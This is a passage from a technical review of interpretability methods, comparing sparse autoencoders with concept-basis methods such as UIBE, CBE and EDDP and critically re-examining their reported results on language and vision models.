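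The live latents may not all be useful either. On Pythia, the 90th percentile of similarity between directions was 0.63 for the new method and 0.33 for TopK, which is consistent with some live latents sharing a concept. The paper treats a high value as good on Pythia and a low value as good on Llama, so it doesn't establish whether the latents are redundant.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often has several latents where a smaller one has one. Suppose the activations for patches of sky have strength 5 and vary in direction by up to 20° on either side of their average. A single latent along the average leaves a squared error of 2.9 at either extreme. Two latents, one at each extreme, remove that error while still using only one active latent per patch. The objective penalizes active latents but not dictionary size, so it doesn't penalize adding the second latent.

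This can happen even when the data contain no finer concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the right number of concepts was two. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty weights.

Some splits are harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", which a user can easily recognise and combine. But in the small language model GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a simple two-way distinction spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. A split between old coins and old buildings is correct if the network really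 has separate directions for them, but the reconstruction loss alone cannot distinguish this case from the random dictionary.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still looks right. Suppose "dog" adds (1, 0) to an embedding and "poodle" adds a further (0, 1), so a poodle patch is at (1, 1). With one latent for each concept, both are active on the poodle patch, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the poodle latent's direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), that latent alone reconstructs the patch with a value of 1.41. The dog latent can then have an encoder direction of (1, −1), which makes it 0 on poodles, so it detects only dogs other than poodles. Both arrangements reconstruct the patch perfectly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty and one fewer active latent.

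Chanin and colleagues produced this error in a toy model with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general concept was 0 whenever the more specific concept was active.

They then looked for absorption in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. One latent detected tokens that start with "s" with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.81, but it was 0 on the token "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with s" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its value was about five times as high, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting the "short"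 latent to 0 greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with s" component from it.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rates were as high as about 0.35, but they depend on thresholds set by hand, and the tests on real models covered only first letters. These tests don't show how often absorption happens in vision models. If a "poodle" latent absorbed part of a "dog" latent in a vision SAE, the "dog" latent's mask would leave out poodles, so its precision could be high while its recall was low.

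The same pressure applies to UIBE with wholes and their parts. An SAE must at least preserve the missing information in the other latent's direction, but UIBE doesn't have to preserve it.

### Three remedies for absorption

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before. For example, the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. If the smallest dictionary contains "dog" but not "poodle", a dog latent of 0 leaves an error of 2 on the poodle patch, while a value of 1 leaves an error of 1. Training therefore favors keeping the dog latent active on poodles. Shi and colleagues report that the Matryoshka design reduced first-letter absorption on Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. In models trained on board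 games, where researchers know the true concepts, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalises high cosine similarity between decoder directions. In the poodle example, the correct directions are perpendicular and the absorbing ones have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the penalty discourages absorption. But it would equally discourage learning the correct directions for two related concepts that the network represents along similar directions. The closest pair of supervised directions on ResNet18 is about as similar as the absorbing pair.

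In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute absorption to L1 and TopK treating each input separately. For each latent, their cross-sample consistency penalty takes the square root of the sum of the latent's squared values across a batch. It adds the same quantity for the latent with the most similar direction, then multiplies the total by the squared cosine between the two directions.

Suppose a batch has 100 dog patches, 20 of which are poodles. The table compares the correct latents with two degrees of absorption.

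| Share of "dog" that the poodle latent takes over on poodles | L1 penalty | Sum of the two lengths | Squared cosine | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 14.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 114 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| All | 108 | 15.3 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

The L1 penalty favours full absorption. The sum of lengths is lowest at one-third absorption, so on its own it would reduce absorption but not remove it. Only the squared cosine gives the correct latents the lowest penalty. This factor has almost the same effect as OrtSAE's penalty, which may explain why the two methods perform so similarly.

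Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, using five training runs per method and 65,536 latents. Fidelity measures how well replacing the original activation with its reconstruction preserves the model's output, and its maximum is 1.

| SAE | Absorption | Average cosine with the most similar latent | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
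| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| Cross-sample consistency | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

All three remedies clearly reduce absorption. The intervals for OrtSAE and the consistency penalty overlap, so these runs do not establish that either is better. Jin and colleagues set Matryoshka aside because it reconstructs less well, but here it loses only about 0.002 in fidelity and has by far the lowest absorption. The evidence on splitting is weaker. The average number of latents per letter fell from 1.10 with BatchTopK to 1.04 with the consistency penalty, but the intervals overlap.

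### Merged concepts

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries produce a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts, one latent mixes several concepts that tend to occur together.

In one example, an SAE has a single latent for two perpendicular concepts. The general concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the specific one in 10%. A latent that points along the general concept leaves an average error of 0.10. Tilting it 17° towards the specific concept lowers the error to its minimum of 0.07. (PCA without mean subtraction gives the same direction.) A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as the untilted one.

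The outcome depends on how the concepts are related:

- If they occur independently, the latent represents one of them correctly, and the offset c absorbs the average of the other.
- If they merely tend to occur together, the latent mixes them under a weak L1 penalty, but a strong enough penalty can prevent it.
- If they tend to avoid each other, the latent includes a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty does not help.

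Chanin and colleagues (2025) looked for hedging in real language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move along the new one's. They measured this movement, subtracted what random directions would give, and compared SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse in the small SAEs, but all of them showed some. Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are small. They reduce absorption but increase hedging, and the balance depends on how much weight each inner dictionary gets in the loss.

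Even a dictionary of the right size can merge concepts if the number of active latents is wrong. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 has separate latents for "car" and "wheel", and a patch contains both at strength 1. The error is 1 whichever latent is active. Tilting the car latent slightly towards "wheel" always lowers the total error, because the error on patches with both falls in proportion to the angle, while the error on patches with only a car rises with the square of the angle.

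In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an average of 11 concepts were active at once. SAEs with an average of 11 active latents recovered the concepts exactly. With 5 active latents, every latent mixed concepts, while with 18, some did but many were still correct. In a smaller model with an average of two active concepts, reducing the average number of active latents to 1.8 caused mixing. Having too few active latents therefore seems to cause more mixing than having too many.

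UIBE and EDDP may also have this problem, since their target of one active detector per patch is probably too low. We would expect a target that low to produce mixtures like the "red car" detector in the earlier example. The comparison is only approximate, because these methods have no reconstruction error to cause the mixing.

Whether a merged latent is an error also depends on the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may store two correlated concepts along one direction, in which case an SAE that merges them describes the network correctly. The researcher knows which case applies in a toy model, but in a trained network a merged latent could be either an error or an accurate description of how the network stores the concepts.

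### Similar directions that are not active together

OrtSAE and UIBE both discourage similar directions, even for concepts that never appear in the same patch. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that this rule is wrong for hierarchical concepts. "Collie" and "spaniel" may have similar directions because both are kinds of dog, while each is perpendicular to the direction for "dog". The similarity does little harm if no patch shows both breeds.

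The paper replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. At each step it finds the direction with the largest projection, subtracts the activation's component along that direction, and continues with the remainder. Suppose the dictionary contains collie at (1, 0), spaniel at (0.8, 0.6) and grass at (0, 1), and the patch's activation is (3, 0.3). The first projections are 3 for collie, 2.58 for spaniel and 0.3 for grass. An encoder that kept the two largest would choose both breeds. Matching pursuit chooses collie and subtracts its component, which leaves (0, 0.3). The projections are now 0, 0.18 and 0.3, so it chooses grass next, and the reconstruction is exact.

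The researchers tested this on 20 artificial concepts, 11 general and nine specific. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but distorted the similarities among concepts at the same level. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of structure, but its performance degraded when concepts at the same level were too similar.

On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, it explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. The directions in its dictionaries were more similar to each other overall, but those active on the same input were better separated. The algorithm largely produces that separation, because subtracting one direction also removes most of the projection onto any similar one. The separation is therefore weak evidence that the network organises its concepts this way.

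The higher explained variance has a similar weakness, since a step-by-step encoder can do more than a single linear layer. Shi and colleagues mention an argument that the network's own layers may not be able to read features that only a step-by-step procedure can extract, though nobody has tested this directly. The case against uniform separation is still good, because it requires only that some related concepts have similar directions, as the closest supervised pairs do.

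### How the two families differ

| | UIBE and EDDP | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Main training signal | Few, definite detector outputs on each patch | Low reconstruction error with few active latents |
| Output for a concept | Between 0 and 1 | Any strength from 0 upwards |
| Number of directions | At most D in the published experiments | Commonly 8 to 32 times D |
| Rare concepts | Each detector must reach a minimum share of patches | No minimum share |
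| Encoding directions | EDDP estimates them from the detectors' projections; UIBE does not learn them | The decoder learns them |

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) discuss these differences in an appendix but report no experiment comparing EDDP with an SAE. They emphasise that EDDP's sigmoid makes the presence of concepts sparse, whereas an SAE makes the strengths of concepts sparse. For example, projections of 7 and 12 both give a sigmoid output above 0.99 when the threshold is 2 and the margin is 1, while an SAE has to preserve the difference to rebuild the activation. The sigmoid output is easier to interpret as a yes or no, but it discards information about strength that the network may use.

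The SAE's reconstruction error directly measures what its latents miss. Shi and colleagues cite a fit to SAEs of different sizes on Gemma 2 9B, which implies that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained even with an unlimited dictionary, though this extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested. UIBE and EDDP have no equivalent measure. Coverage comes closest, but a patch that counts as covered because of a "sky" detector may contain much that the detector doesn't capture.

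Reconstruction error also gives the most weight to directions along which activations vary most, whether or not they affect the network's output. In one language model, an SAE trained on reconstruction had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two. Replacing the component along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token except the first, barely changed the model's output.

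## Tying directions to the network's predictions

UIBE and standard sparse autoencoders use only the activations of one layer, so they can learn a direction that sorts patches well but has no effect on the network's predictions. For example, ResNet18 averages the patch embeddings after its last convolutional layer and computes a linear score for each of 365 scene classes from that average. The class probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so they can vary along at most 364 independent directions. The layer has 512 dimensions, which leaves at least 148 independent directions in which activations can move without changing any prediction. A detector could perfectly identify a concept encoded in those directions, such as grass as opposed to gravel, even though the concept has no effect on the prediction.

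### Removing every detected concept

CBE adds a term to UIBE's objective, the CNN Classifier Loss, that brings in the rest of the network. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that recognises a park by its people, trees and benches. If we removed all three concepts from the activations, the network should no longer be able to tell which class the image belongs to. The term applies this test during training:

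1. For each patch, compute how far its projection lies above each detector's threshold, d_i = w_i·x − b_i.
2. Move the patch back to the threshold of every detector that accepts it: x' = x − Σ σ(5d_i) d_i w_i. The factor σ(5d_i) is a smooth switch, close to 1 for detected concepts and close to 0 for the others.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered patches and compute the entropy of the class probabilities.

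The loss is minus this entropy, so it is lowest when all classes are equally likely. With 365 classes, the highest possible entropy is 8.5 bits.

In the two-channel example, the sky patch at (3, 4) lies 3 above the sky threshold and 2 below the wheel threshold. Step 2 subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves the patch to (1.2, 1.6). The sky output falls from 0.95 to 0.5, and the wheel output stays at 0.12.

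| Network | S1, UIBE | S1, CBE | S2, UIBE | S2, CBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| VGG16BN | 47.6 | 49.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| ResNet50 | 124.7 | 131.7 | 18.5 | 26.9 |

The published gains in S2 are 11.6%, 2.9% and 45.8%, but the first two are 11.1% and 3.6% when calculated from the scores. On VGG16BN, CBE scores only 2% higher than the natural basis, which scores 11.9.

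These gains measure the combined effect of the new term and CBE's changes to UIBE's weights and starting values. Doumanoglou and colleagues report no scores for the new weights without the new term.

### Concepts or output classes

The detectors' labels changed more than the scores did. On ResNet50, the action-recognition network, most CBE detectors match actions. The table gives the number of detectors in each of the four largest categories, with the number of distinct labels in brackets.

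| Category | Natural basis | UIBE | CBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 336 (86) | 140 (73) | 1,082 (120) |
| Objects | 295 (35) | 289 (39) | 403 (44) |
| Textures | 357 (27) | 665 (39) | 37 (25) |
| Scenes | 126 (43) | 332 (42) | 104 (52) |

CBE matches 47 more distinct actions than UIBE, and the gains and losses across all other categories sum to zero. On ResNet18, which classifies scenes, the number of scene detectors rose from 117 to 258, and the number of object detectors fell from 248 to 174. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider this plausible because the directions now fit what each network was trained to do.

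A less favorable explanation is that the learned directions may be close to the ones the network uses to score its classes. The layer is one linear step away from the output, so learning such directions is an easy way to make the predictions uncertain. From a "typing" detector of this kind, we would learn only that the network has a "typing" class, which we already knew. It would still score well on S2, because the labels for ResNet50 include 210 actions.

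The natural basis gives some support to both explanations. It was not trained with CBE's term, yet it has 336 action detectors on ResNet50 and 261 scene detectors on ResNet18, so this layer clearly represents such concepts. On ResNet18, CBE only restores the scene detectors that UIBE had lost. But on ResNet50 it has three times as many action detectors as the natural basis, about nine for each action label, and almost no texture detectors. This difference is probably due in part to a pull towards the output classes. Measuring the angles between the learned directions and the network's class weights would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

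### Why reading and writing need two directions

CBE removes a concept by moving the patch along the concept's decoding direction, which can change other things as well. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains the problem with a simple model of an activation:

x = αs + βd.

Here s is the concept's encoding direction (the signal) and α is the concept's strength. The distractor, βd, is unrelated to the concept. To read α alone, a detector needs a direction w with w·s = 1 that is perpendicular to d, just as the earlier "car" detector had to be perpendicular to the encoding direction of "red".

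Suppose "boat" moves an activation along (1, 0) and brightness, the distractor, moves it along (0.6, 0.8). The correct decoding direction w is then (1, −0.75). If brightness instead moved activations along (−0.6, 0.8), the correct w would be (1, 0.75). The encoding direction of "boat" stays the same, but the decoding direction turns by 74° because it has to cancel the distractor.

A patch with boat strength 4 and brightness 5 lies at (7, 4). To remove the boat, we can subtract 4 × (1, 0). This leaves (3, 4), which is a brightness of 5 and no boat. If we instead move along w until the reading is 0, we arrive at (4.44, 5.92). The boat is gone there too, but the brightness has risen to 7.4. A network whose prediction depends on brightness but not on boats would change its prediction, and we would wrongly conclude that it uses the boat.

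Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, produced this kind of false alarm in a two-dimensional experiment. Their model was insensitive to a concept, but the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept gave a sensitivity that varied with the distractor's angle. An estimate of the encoding direction correctly gave zero at every angle.

They found the same difference in real networks. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, to measure how each concept changed the activations. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the estimated encoding direction was closer to the measured change, while the classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

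Retraining VGG16 to ignore the timestamp worked better with the encoding direction than with classifier weights. The share of the evidence for its predictions that came from the timestamp area fell from 62% to 26% with the encoding direction, but only to 54% with the best set of classifier weights. On ResNet18, neither kind of direction made much difference, and the share fell from 30% to 28% at best.

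### Signal vectors

EDDP learns a pair of directions for each concept. The detector supplies the decoding direction w, and EDDP estimates the encoding direction from the detector's readings, z = w·x:

ŝ = cov[x, z] / var[z].

For each channel, the formula gives the average change when the reading rises by 1. For example, four patches that combine boat strengths of 0 and 4 with brightnesses of 0 and 5 lie at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 4) and (7, 4), and their readings are 0, 4, 0 and 4. The readings have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4 with the first channel and 0 with the second, so ŝ is (1, 0). Brightness does not affect ŝ because its average is the same with and without a boat.

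The formula fails when concepts exclude one another. Suppose "car" lies along (1, 0), "tree" lies along (0, 1), and every patch shows one or the other at a strength of about 4. Across all patches, "tree" falls as much as "car" rises, so the formula gives roughly (1, −1) for "car". Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) therefore use only the patches the detector accepts, and call the result the signal vector. Among the car patches, "tree" no longer falls as "car" rises, and the estimate becomes (1, 0).

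The restriction depends on the strengths of different concepts being independent among the accepted patches. If the patches with the strongest "car" readings also tend to contain wheels, the signal vector for "car" will tilt towards "wheel". Estimates for rare concepts may also be unreliable, because on ResNet18 a detector with the minimum of 400 patches provides only 400 examples for estimating 512 numbers.

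The readings themselves are accurate only if each detector ignores the other concepts. EDDP encourages this with the filter-signal orthogonality term,

√(average of cos²(w_i, ŝ_j) over pairs with i ≠ j),

which is the typical cosine between a detector and another concept's signal vector. Without the term, its value was often about 0.1. With it, the value fell to about 0.02, still above the limit of 0.01 that EDDP sets. Doumanoglou and colleagues regard 0.1 as fairly close to perpendicular, but for random directions in 512 dimensions the value would be 0.044. The term also does nothing about distractors that match no learned concept, as brightness might.

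### Checking the pairs by changing images

Nobody knows the true encoding directions in a real network, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked the signal vectors indirectly, using activation maximisation. They started with images in which a detector was confident and changed the pixels over 40 steps to raise the detector's output further. They recorded the patch embeddings along the way, fitted a line through them, and compared its direction with the signal vector. If the signal vector for "boat" is right, making an image look more like a boat should move its activations along that vector.

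On both ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the cosine similarities were above 0.7, with or without the orthogonality term. Agreement was clearly lower when the signal vectors were estimated from all patches instead of only the accepted ones.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°, which is much smaller than chance would produce in hundreds of dimensions but still not a close match. For each set, the researchers tested 100 pairs with ten images per pair, and chose only from detectors that Network Dissection had counted as interpretable. On EfficientNet, only about 200 of the 1,120 detectors qualified.

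The signal vector and the fitted line might agree somewhat for any direction, because both start from the same w and both reflect how images can make activations vary. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show how much of the agreement this explains, but the paper does not include this control.

### Uncertainty Region Alignment

EDDP also replaces CBE's classifier term. CBE removes the concepts that a patch contains but leaves the outputs of all the other detectors confidently negative. These negative outputs can also be evidence, since the absence of trains counts against "train station". Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) therefore move every patch towards a point where all the detectors are at their thresholds, and require the network's prediction there to be as uncertain as possible. They call this Uncertainty Region Alignment.

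In the two-channel example, this point is (2.8, 0.4), where the sky and wheel detectors both output 0.5. CBE moved the sky patch to (1.2, 1.6), where the wheel detector's output was still well below 0.5.

The method has two forms. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the detectors' directions, Ŝ the matrix of signal vectors, and ⁺ the pseudo-inverse, which extends matrix inversion to matrices that are not square. The full shift, which the method subtracts from x, is

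- unconstrained: (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − b), which leads to the nearest point where all detectors are undecided;
- constrained: Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − b), which reaches such a point by moving only along the signal vectors.

In training, each patch moves a random 10% to 50% of the full shift, which worked better than moving the whole way. EDDP has two versions: EDDP-U uses the unconstrained form, while EDDP-C uses the constrained form and adds the orthogonality term.

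These formulas constrain individual directions less than the idea suggests. If there are as many independent detectors as dimensions, all of them are undecided at only one point. Every patch moves towards that point, the two forms are identical, and the term can affect the directions only through the point's location. With 448 detectors on ResNet18, the full unconstrained shift preserves each patch's component in the 64 dimensions that no detector uses, so the term also favours sets that leave nothing important there. But it gives the same value for any two sets of directions that span the same dimensions and share the same undecided point, even if one set detects "red" and "car" and the other detects mixtures of them. CBE's term can distinguish such sets because the concepts it removes depend on what each detector finds in the patch.

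This makes one result hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced CBE's classifier term with the unconstrained form, S2 rose from 31.5 to 32.2 on ResNet18 and from 26.9 to 33.0 on ResNet50. Both sets have as many detectors as dimensions, so the new term could act only through one point. Much of the gain on ResNet50 may have come from dropping the classifier term. A run with neither term would show whether it did.

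When EDDP-U learns 2,048 directions on ResNet50, it has 709 action detectors, well below CBE's 1,082 but about twice as many as the natural basis has. CBE's pull towards the output classes is therefore unlikely to be the only reason so many directions match actions.

### What alignment changes

Doumanoglou and colleagues measure a concept's influence on a class with a procedure called RCAV. It adds five times the concept's signal vector to every patch of an image and records whether the probability of the class rises or falls. The score runs from −1, if the probability falls on every image, to 1, if it rises on every image. A score counts as significant if it differs enough from the scores of 100 noise vectors, which come from classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

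| Network | Alignment | S1 | S2 | Significant directions | Significant class-direction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 47.1 | 29.0 | 291 | 2,104 |
| ResNet18 | EDDP-U | 47.5 | 32.1 | 264 | 1,565 |
| ResNet18 | EDDP-C | 46.3 | 31.3 | 304 | 1,692 |
| EfficientNet | None | 28.7 | 16.0 | 93 | 216 |
| EfficientNet | EDDP-U | 31.4 | 16.5 | 107 | 243 |
| EfficientNet | EDDP-C | 28.6 | 16.4 | 673 | 1,484 |
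| ResNet50 | None | 157.5 | 30.8 | 370 | 548 |
| ResNet50 | EDDP-U | 162.9 | 34.2 | 393 | 570 |
| ResNet50 | EDDP-C | 113.9 | 36.7 | 1,353 | 3,913 |

EDDP-U improves S2 by 11% on ResNet18 and ResNet50 and by 3% on EfficientNet, with little change in the number of directions that have a significant effect on at least one class. EDDP-C greatly increases the directions' influence on predictions in two of the networks. On ResNet50, it raises the number of significant directions from 370 to 1,353 but lowers S1 from 157.5 to 113.9.

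ResNet18 doesn't fit this pattern. The number of significant directions barely rises, and the number of significant pairs falls from 2,104 to 1,692. An appendix to the same paper gives 296 directions and 1,892 pairs for what seems to be the same setting, so even the small rise in directions is doubtful.

EDDP-C differs from EDDP-U in both the form of alignment and the orthogonality term. The appendix separates the two, and for ResNet50 it gives the following results:

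| Alignment | Orthogonality term | S1 | S2 | Significant directions | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No | 162.9 | 34.2 | 393 | 570 |
| Constrained | No | 164.8 | 30.6 | 1,154 | 2,250 |
| Unconstrained | Yes | 109.4 | 36.5 | 1,676 | 7,946 |
| Constrained | Yes | 113.9 | 36.7 | 1,353 | 3,913 |

S1 falls when the orthogonality term is added. Constrained alignment alone leaves S1 intact and almost triples the number of significant directions, though S2 drops. The most influential set of directions comes from combining the orthogonality term with unconstrained alignment. On EfficientNet, too, this combination gives nearly as many significant directions (668) as full EDDP-C (673). The main comparison therefore credits constrained alignment with an effect that the orthogonality term can produce without it.

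Chance alone could produce many of the significant pairs on ResNet18. The network has 448 × 365 = 163,520 pairs, and the researchers divide the usual 0.05 threshold by this number. If the p-value is the share of the 100 noise vectors that do at least as well as the real one, a pair is significant only if the real vector beats all 100. A direction no better than noise would do that about once in 101 attempts, or about 1,600 times over all the pairs, and less often if there are ties. The ResNet18 counts, from 1,565 to 2,104, are not far from that, so a "significant" pair on this network is weak evidence that the concept matters for the class.

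### Interpretability against influence

Doumanoglou and colleagues also average the absolute values of the RCAV scores over all concepts and classes. The table gives this average for sets with as many directions as dimensions.

| Network | Natural basis | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
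| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

They conclude that more interpretable sets tend to be somewhat less influential. The tendency is clear only on ResNet18, where PCA has the lowest precision (0.25, against 0.82 for EDDP-U) and the highest influence. On EfficientNet and Inception-v3 the sets differ by 0.01, and on ResNet50 only PCA stands out. On VGG16 the tendency reverses, since EDDP's directions are both the most influential and far more precise than PCA's.

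Their explanation is that a less interpretable direction mixes several concepts and so affects many classes, while a clear concept affects only a few. This is reasonable in itself, but it does not fit this measure well, because RCAV ignores the size of a change and class probabilities must add up to 1. A direction that raised only the "baseball field" score would slightly lower the probability of every other class on every image, so it would get the maximum influence for all 365 classes. Low averages come from effects whose sign varies from image to image, not from affecting few classes.

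A comparison with supervised directions on ResNet18 has a similar weakness. For each label, the researchers tested whether an encoding direction learned from human labels had more influence than every EDDP signal vector with the same label. It did in 34% of cases, and they treat anything below 50% as a sign that the supervised directions are less influential. But if all the directions were equally influential, the supervised one would rank first half the time against one signal vector and only a third of the time against two, so 34% may mean that the supervised directions and signal vectors are about equally influential.

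EDDP-C's influence scores are also partly circular. Constrained alignment trains the directions so that moving activations along the signal vectors changes the network's predictions, and RCAV then tests whether the same movement changes the predictions. A high score shows that the training succeeded, but a mixture of concepts could score just as well. Circularity does not fully explain the scores, because the orthogonality term does not use predictions and still raised the number of significant directions on ResNet50 from 393 to 1,676.

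Interventions with a predictable outcome avoid most of this problem. Doumanoglou and colleagues suppressed a watermark planted in a toy network. They also edited ResNet18's activations for a photograph it had classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Replacing "road" with "building" changed the prediction to "apartment building" at 22%. Replacing "building" with "airplane" instead changed it to "runway" at 57%. Alignment trains only for uncertainty, so the objective did not specify that an airplane should lead to a runway. However, both edits were to a single photograph, and the paper gives no success rate over a larger set.

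## How well the directions match human labels

EDDP's directions usually affect predictions no more than raw neurons do, as measured by the average influence score. The case for learning them therefore depends largely on whether they are easier to understand. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) tested this on the last convolutional layer of five networks. The table gives their results for ResNet18 with 512 detectors, one for each dimension of the layer. NMF has no column because it returns the natural basis with this many detectors.

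| | Natural basis | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| S1 | 34.6 | 19.4 | 52.5 | 50.3 |
| S2 | 18.7 | 5.6 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Coverage | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Redundancy | 1.79 | 10.05 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Detectors with IoU above 0.04 | 414 | 180 | 407 | 407 |
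| Distinct labels among them | 204 | 63 | 264 | 269 |

EDDP-U has twice the S2 of the natural basis and clearly higher precision. Recall is about 0.2 for both, so an average detector misses about four-fifths of the patches that have its label.

Slightly more raw neurons than EDDP detectors pass Network Dissection's threshold (414 against 407), but the EDDP detectors cover more distinct labels and match them better. EDDP-U has 29% more distinct labels than the raw neurons, which is far too small an increase to double S2 on its own. Most of the gain comes from better matches, since the best IoU for each label averages roughly 0.14 for EDDP-U and 0.09 for the neurons.

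EDDP-U also has a higher S2 than its predecessors UIBE and CBE on this layer, but a lower S1. Repeated labels account for 38 of CBE's 69 S1 points, compared with 15 of EDDP-U's 53.

### What an IoU of 0.04 allows

Suppose the human masks for "sky" cover 10,000 pixels across the dataset. Three very different detectors would all have an IoU of about 0.04:

| Pixels accepted | Sky pixels among them | Precision | Recall |
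|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 100% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 770 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 250,000 | 10,000 | 4% | 100% |

If the dataset had only 250,000 pixels, the detector in the last row would accept all of them.

Large masks can reach the 0.04 IoU threshold by chance. A mask that covers a random 5% of the pixels has an IoU of 0.045 with any label that covers 30% of them. Network Dissection tries about 1,200 labels for each direction, so a large mask is more likely to match a common one. Chance matches are not a serious concern in the ResNet18 comparison, because the average neuron accepts only 0.35% of the patches and the average EDDP-U detector 0.25%. A random mask's IoU cannot exceed the share of pixels it covers, so masks this small need a real match to reach 0.04.

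Choosing the label on one set of images and scoring it on another also removes most chance matches, but a label only loosely related to what the detector responds to can still pass. When Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) broke down ResNet18's prediction for a photograph of a baseball field, the explanation included the concepts "martial arts gym" and "indoor cavern" as well as "batter's box". They list misleading labels as one possible reason that irrelevant concepts sometimes appear to influence a class.

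### The other four networks

The next table compares raw neurons with EDDP-U on the other networks, again with as many detectors as dimensions.

| Network | Precision, neurons | Precision, EDDP-U | Average precision, neurons | Average precision, EDDP-U | S2, neurons | S2, EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 16.6 | 33.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 14.3 | 32.1 |
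| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

On VGG16, EDDP-U barely improves on the neurons, and slightly fewer distinct labels pass the threshold for EDDP-U than for the neurons (86 against 90). NMF does about as well as EDDP-U with fewer detectors. With 448 detectors, NMF has a precision of 0.62 against EDDP-U's 0.59, and with 384 it has a slightly higher S2 (9.7 against 9.4).

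One possible reason is that Broden's labels are too coarse. Of the 377 EDDP-U detectors that pass on VGG16, 267 are labeled as object parts, but they share only 14 labels, or about 19 detectors per label. VGG16 learned to classify ImageNet, whose classes include more than 100 dog breeds. If the network has separate directions for the heads of different breeds, "head" might be the only Broden label that fits them. The detectors could also be redundant, and S2 can't distinguish the two cases.

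On EfficientNet, PCA has a higher S1 than EDDP-U (48.0 against 40.4), but its S2 is only 3.1. PCA's S1 is high because it sums many weak matches. Its 1,280 directions have an average IoU of just under 0.04, and only 179 of them pass, with 38 distinct labels.

On ResNet18, increasing the number of detectors from 384 to 512 raises EDDP-U's S2 from 28.0 to 37.8. On ResNet50, increasing it from 1,536 to 2,048 raises S1 from 128 to 209 but leaves S2 at about 33. The extra ResNet50 detectors mostly repeat labels that the smaller set already had.

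### How fair the baselines are

Good coverage and redundancy values show that EDDP's training worked, but they are weak evidence that its detectors correspond to concepts, because the confidence and sparsity terms train for something very close to these two metrics.

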